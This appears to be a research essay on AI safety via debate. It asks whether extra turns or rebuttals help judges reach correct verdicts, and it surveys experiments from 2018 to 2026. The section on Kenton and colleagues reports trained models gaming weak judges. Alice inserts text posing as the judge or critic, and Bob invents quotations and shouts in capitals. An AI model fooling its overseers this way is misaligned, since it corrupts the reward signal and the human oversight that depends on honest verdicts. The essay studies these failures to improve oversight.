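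Suppose Alice wants a high score, Bob claims he can hold her to 4 or less, and they may play only two moves. After Alice's first move, Bob can either end the game with a score of 10 or let it continue to a third move, with which Alice would score 5. The true value is 5, so Bob's claim is false, but they can't show this in two moves. Alice claims that the question needs more than two moves. Her claim stands because Bob can end the game within two moves only by accepting a score of 10, which would refute his own claim. If he could have ended the game with a score of 4, he would have done so, and her claim would have failed.

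A successful claim of this kind shows only that playing out the game takes too long. In a game with two piles of 1,000 stones, for example, players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The second player can always win by copying each move in the other pile. The first player can still make the game last well past 100 moves by taking one stone at a time, even though one sentence is enough to explain who wins.

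Irving and colleagues also worry that debaters will plead ignorance too often or too rarely. If they do it too often, debate becomes useless, but people will at least notice. It is harder to notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and the opponent failed to point this out. Most of the formats in the table don't let debaters plead ignorance. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs in 2026, with results similar to or worse than training without a critic, but a draw is not the same as a defended claim that time is too short.

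The second proposal from 2018 is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If each new statement is still changing the judge's mind near the end, the debate isn't working. In the holiday debate, each statement might change the judge's mind, and whoever spoke last would win.

The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop, however, because a judge who hasn't yet heard about the passport may feel sure about Bali. An unchanging opinion can also mislead. In Kovařík and Carey's example of ten random bits, the judge's estimate doesn't move until the last bit. An opinion may also stay the same because the judge is stubborn or because both debaters have missed the same flaw.

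Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's opinion before and after the debate. This shows whether the debate changed the judge's mind, but not whether the judge's opinion had settled by the third round. If the judge is a language model, an experimenter could test this by asking a fresh copy of the model for a verdict on the transcript so far after each round, so that no earlier verdict influences a later one.

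## What happened when experiments changed the number of turns

Measuring the effect of an extra turn requires keeping the questions, the debaters, the judge and the amount of text the same, and none of the main experiments keeps all four the same. They also measure different outcomes. Some count how often the judge reaches the right verdict. Others train a model on those verdicts, or imitate such training, and count how often the model's own answers are right.

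### Experiments before 2025

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018, on pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters took turns revealing one pixel each to argue over which digit a picture showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only those pixels. With four random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 48.2% of the time, and with six, 59.4%. When the debaters chose the pixels, it was right 85.2% of the time with four and 88.9% with six, so two more turns added 3.7 percentage points. But each turn also revealed another pixel, so the improvement may have come only from the judge seeing more of the picture.

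In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions, first with one turn and then with two. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither length made human judges significantly more accurate. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could end the debate themselves, and Khan and colleagues note that they sometimes did so too early. We can't easily learn about the effect of length from debates like these, because judges who choose when to stop will probably go on longer when the question is difficult.

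Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debate 400 questions about stories that the judge could not read. They varied the number of rounds, up to six, and both sides argued simultaneously in each round. The language models that served as judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the weaker judges, became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed steady. But in consultancy, judges became more accurate with more rounds, and honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge who has asked several questions is less inclined to go along with the consultant.

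They still used three rounds in their main experiments because this was the shortest debate in which a debater could make a case, criticise the opponent's and then defend its own, not because it made the judge more accurate.

Khan and colleagues infer that extra rounds help the debater with the wrong answer, but another of their measurements suggests the opposite. They generated 16 candidates for each statement and had GPT-4-Turbo estimate how persuasive each one was. Over three rounds, these estimates rose for debaters with the right answer and fell for those with the wrong one. Later rounds may make the correct debater more persuasive to a strong judge but still confuse a weaker one.

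More rounds also mean more text, since six rounds are twice as long as three at the same word limit per round. In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Debaters also wasted later turns, and a common mistake was to repeat a quotation from an earlier round when the story contained another that would have settled the question. Human judges got 12% of the debates wrong, and in 67% of those cases the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

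Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared debate with a format that had the same number of speeches but no replies. In the debates, two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, each gave two speeches about a hidden story and read each other's first speech before writing the second. In the other format, called double consultancy, each side also gave two speeches but never read the other's. In effect, this compares two simultaneous rounds with one long round.

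Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so most of the benefit of these debates seems to come from hearing both sides rather than from the replies. The speakers differed slightly, though, because Arnesen and colleagues trained one model to win debates and another to persuade the judge without an opponent. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training the consultants did not produce a similar gain, so replies may matter more once speakers have learned to use them.

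### Adding turns without training the debaters

Elasky and colleagues tested rebuttals in 2026 with much stronger models and nothing hidden from the judge. In their full format, a critic and an author exchange several speeches about the author's program or puzzle solution. In a shorter version, the judge rules right after the critic's opening statement. Both versions use the same solutions. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts.

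| Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24.2 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 21.7 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 16.7 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
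| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 22.4 |

For Gemini, Claude and the larger Qwen pair, adding the critic's opening to the solution cut the error rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. The later speeches changed it by less than one point, which for Gemini is one puzzle out of 120. For these three pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94–99% of the problems. With the larger Qwen pair, the full debate cost about 6 cents per problem and the short one about 2 cents.

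Most of these debates, however, contained no dispute. The critic could agree with the solution, and did so in 68–82% of debates, depending on the pair. Further speeches can hardly change the verdict when the debaters agree. If all the changed verdicts came from disputed debates, a 6% change overall would mean that the later speeches changed the verdict in about a fifth or more of those debates.

A steady error rate can also hide changes that cancel out. With the smaller Qwen pair, the speeches after the critic's opening made the judge more lenient but no more accurate. Between the opening and the end of the debate, the share of cases in which it rejected a correct program fell from 11.4% to 7.5%, while the share in which it accepted a wrong one rose from 11.1% to 14.9%.

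With the larger Qwen pair, the full debate did slightly worse than the short one. The judge's instructions, which required it to construct its own test of the program, may be the reason. In one debate, both debaters correctly described how a program worked, but the judge said the program overwrote the last entry of a list, which the preceding line of code prevents. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the instructions, the difference between the short and full debates disappeared.

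They also checked whether the judge simply benefits from more text or computing time. On the programming problems, they replaced the critic with a second model that wrote and defended its own solution. The larger Qwen judge did no better with two defences than with one, and the smaller one did worse. A second speaker helped a great deal in Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy, but that speaker defended the opposite answer, whereas here the second model might defend the same one.

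A faulty answer key can make a longer debate look worse than it is. In earlier tests by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs it marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced the difference to errors in the benchmark. An automated review of its 1,140 tasks found problems in 646. One task asks for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten values and the judge agreed, but the benchmark's test required nine.

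Rebuttals did better in a 2026 experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment, which imitated training without changing the model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 texts in total, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, answered in one word whether the solution was correct, and the group used the probability it gave to "yes" as the solution's score. They then calculated how often the highest-scoring of ten or twenty solutions would be correct. Picking the highest scorer stands in for training because both favour solutions the judge scores highly.

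On programming problems, solutions picked by the judge's score alone won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critique reversed the drop in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But when Arcadia Alignment added a rebuttal on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, the selected proofs won more often and were correct less often. The judge had to guess from reading a proof whether Lean would accept it, which a computer could have checked without any debate.

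The main experiment had only 28 questions, ten of them about programming. To check whether debate helped merely because it produced more text, Arcadia Alignment let the model think for as long as the longest debate before it wrote a solution. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean proofs.

That check leaves out another difference, the number of judgments behind each score. The judge reads a solution once when there is no critic, but the score is an average over 50 transcripts with a critic and 1,000 with rebuttals, so the judge's random errors largely cancel out. A commenter found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critiques and the best rebuttals made little difference, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Part of the gain from an extra turn may therefore come from asking the judge many more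 times.

One of the programming problems shows that a judge can reach the right verdict because of a wrong argument. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Claude's solution was a formula that gives 6 for a star with two arms of length one. The calculation in a weak critique also gave 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The calculation in a stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and on average four more to reach the other, so both the formula and the stronger critique were wrong.

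Carro and colleagues kept the number of rounds at three and compared debates between two speakers with consultancies by one. Each speaker could write 100 words per turn, on topics such as supersonic airliners. After a debate, the share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The people who judged debates had started ten points lower, so they finished only about nine points ahead, and the debates contained twice as many speeches. Results were mixed when language models judged. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain the fall. The experiment is evidence that an opponent helps people, but one round might have helped them as much as three.

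### Training with a critique and a rebuttal

In their 2026 experiments on contest mathematics, Kenton and colleagues compared Alice's solution alone, the solution with Bob's critique, and both followed by Alice's rebuttal. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on Alice's answer. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share. Kenton and colleagues did not use the correct answers in training, only to measure how often Alice was right and how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth.

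Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began to insert comments posing as the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer when Bob gave a critique. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and then held up instead of falling. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critique closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

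Besides adding Bob's message, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to learn how to cheat, which could explain some of the delay. It is less clear why slower learning would raise the peak.

They also compared debate with other ways of helping the judge. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, with no critique, made Alice learn to fool it even faster. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside Alice also failed to help. This contrasts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic was about as useful as an optimised one. But Arcadia Alignment picked the best of twenty solutions, which is much milder pressure than a full training run, where Alice keeps learning and can adapt to a fixed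 critic.

Kenton and colleagues had to restrict how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, and Alice's accuracy was similar under all three. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the game. The limits also have a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debaters will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

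In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal brought no gain, because the judge's verdicts already stayed accurate with only a critique. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most accurate with three messages, less accurate with two and least accurate with one, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training against the standard judge with only a critique.

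The debates themselves were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and put his claims in capitals. This easily swayed the judge. When Alice had a rebuttal, she replied with capitals, bold type and accusations of her own, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and its verdicts were more accurate. Perhaps even a rude reply helps when the attack relies on a made-up quotation, because the judge can check the solution and find that the words aren't there.

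Besides adding a message, the rebuttal gave Alice the last word and put up to 150 more words in front of the judge. It also reduced the share of training that went to Alice's solutions from about half to a third, but that would tend to slow her progress, so it is unlikely to explain the gain. Kenton and colleagues didn't test a fourth message, which would give Bob the last word. He could then agree with Alice at first and attack only when she could no longer reply.

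A separate test suggests that the judge limits what Bob can achieve. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right, but he improved only slowly when he had to bring the judge to the right verdict. This may be because the judge was hard to persuade or because its votes were too noisy to learn from.

Better verdicts and better solutions don't always go together. When Kenton and colleagues instructed both players to mislead the weakened judge, its verdicts became less accurate, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as without those instructions. They also mention a concurrent project on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. A correct solution can be the best way to win even if the judge rejects many of them. A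 study may therefore miss some of what an extra turn does in training if it reports only the judge's accuracy, or miss that the judge is being fooled if it reports only Alice's.

### Why rebuttals helped in some experiments and not in others

A capable judge may be able to check the first critique without help. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that the rebuttal helped only the weakened judge. It also fits the puzzle results. Gemini 3 Flash solves 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, but it gave the right verdict more than 90% of the time after reading one critique. It could rarely find a puzzle's rule, but it could check a specific objection against the grids. In another test, Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair a judge as strong as the debaters. The benefit of the critic's opening shrank by about three quarters because the new judge was better at assessing solutions alone.

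Weak judges don't always gain from a rebuttal, so this explanation is incomplete. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate with more rounds, and gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing.

Some weak judges seem to lose track of the argument or stop checking it. Elasky and colleagues had a language model review samples of correct verdicts and note whether the judge had checked anything itself. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 67–82% of cases with no critic, 16% with only the critic's opening, and 31% with the full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 61–67%, 25%, and 53%. Both judges checked more often with the full debate than with the opening alone, but the error rates hardly changed.

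In one debate, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input in its last speech but misstated what the program would print. The judge wrongly replied that the program treated 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The decisive objection was in the transcript, but the extra turn didn't help because the judge didn't check the objection.

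Debaters can also fail to move the argument forward. In another debate, a critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program and concluded that the output was wrong. The program's author pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. In the theory, each message narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it, but the second exchange in this debate didn't narrow it.

None of this explains why the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment gained from a third message. I think the critic's honesty matters at least as much as the judge's strength. A rebuttal is most useful when the critic has attacked a correct solution, because there is then a false claim to expose. With Gemini, Claude and the larger Qwen pair, critics wrongly attacked a correct solution in only 0.8–3.5% of debates, so a rebuttal rarely had anything to correct. With the smaller Qwen pair,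 they did so in 10.7% of debates, and the later speeches reduced the number of correct programs the judge rejected.

Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so they made false attacks on every correct solution, and rebuttals helped in two of the three subjects. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding earned no reward. In Khan and colleagues' debates, each side could already answer the other in the second round, and accuracy stopped improving at about that point. The Lean proofs fit less well, because the critics there were just as adversarial and rebuttals made the results worse. The experiments also differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

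If this is right, the rebuttal helps by making up for a judge who doesn't check critiques, so the gain doesn't show that the problems needed a third message in the theoretical sense. The judge in the theory checks every critique it has time to check and would reject a made-up quotation at once.

The remaining possibility is that the problems are too shallow for longer debates to help. These experiments can't test this, because none of them varied the problems' logical depth, meaning the number of alternating choices a problem involves. The problems differed in subject and difficulty, but nobody sorted them by depth.

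Games on Boolean formulas could test whether the number of turns limits which questions a debate can decide, since the experimenter can set how many times the choice passes from one side to the other. Debaters could argue over formulas with two, three and four alternating groups of variables, debating each formula in two, three and four messages with the same total number of words. Accuracy should drop when there are fewer messages than groups. The formulas would have to be too large for Alice to write out her whole strategy in advance, and the debaters would have to be good enough to find winning moves in games that large.
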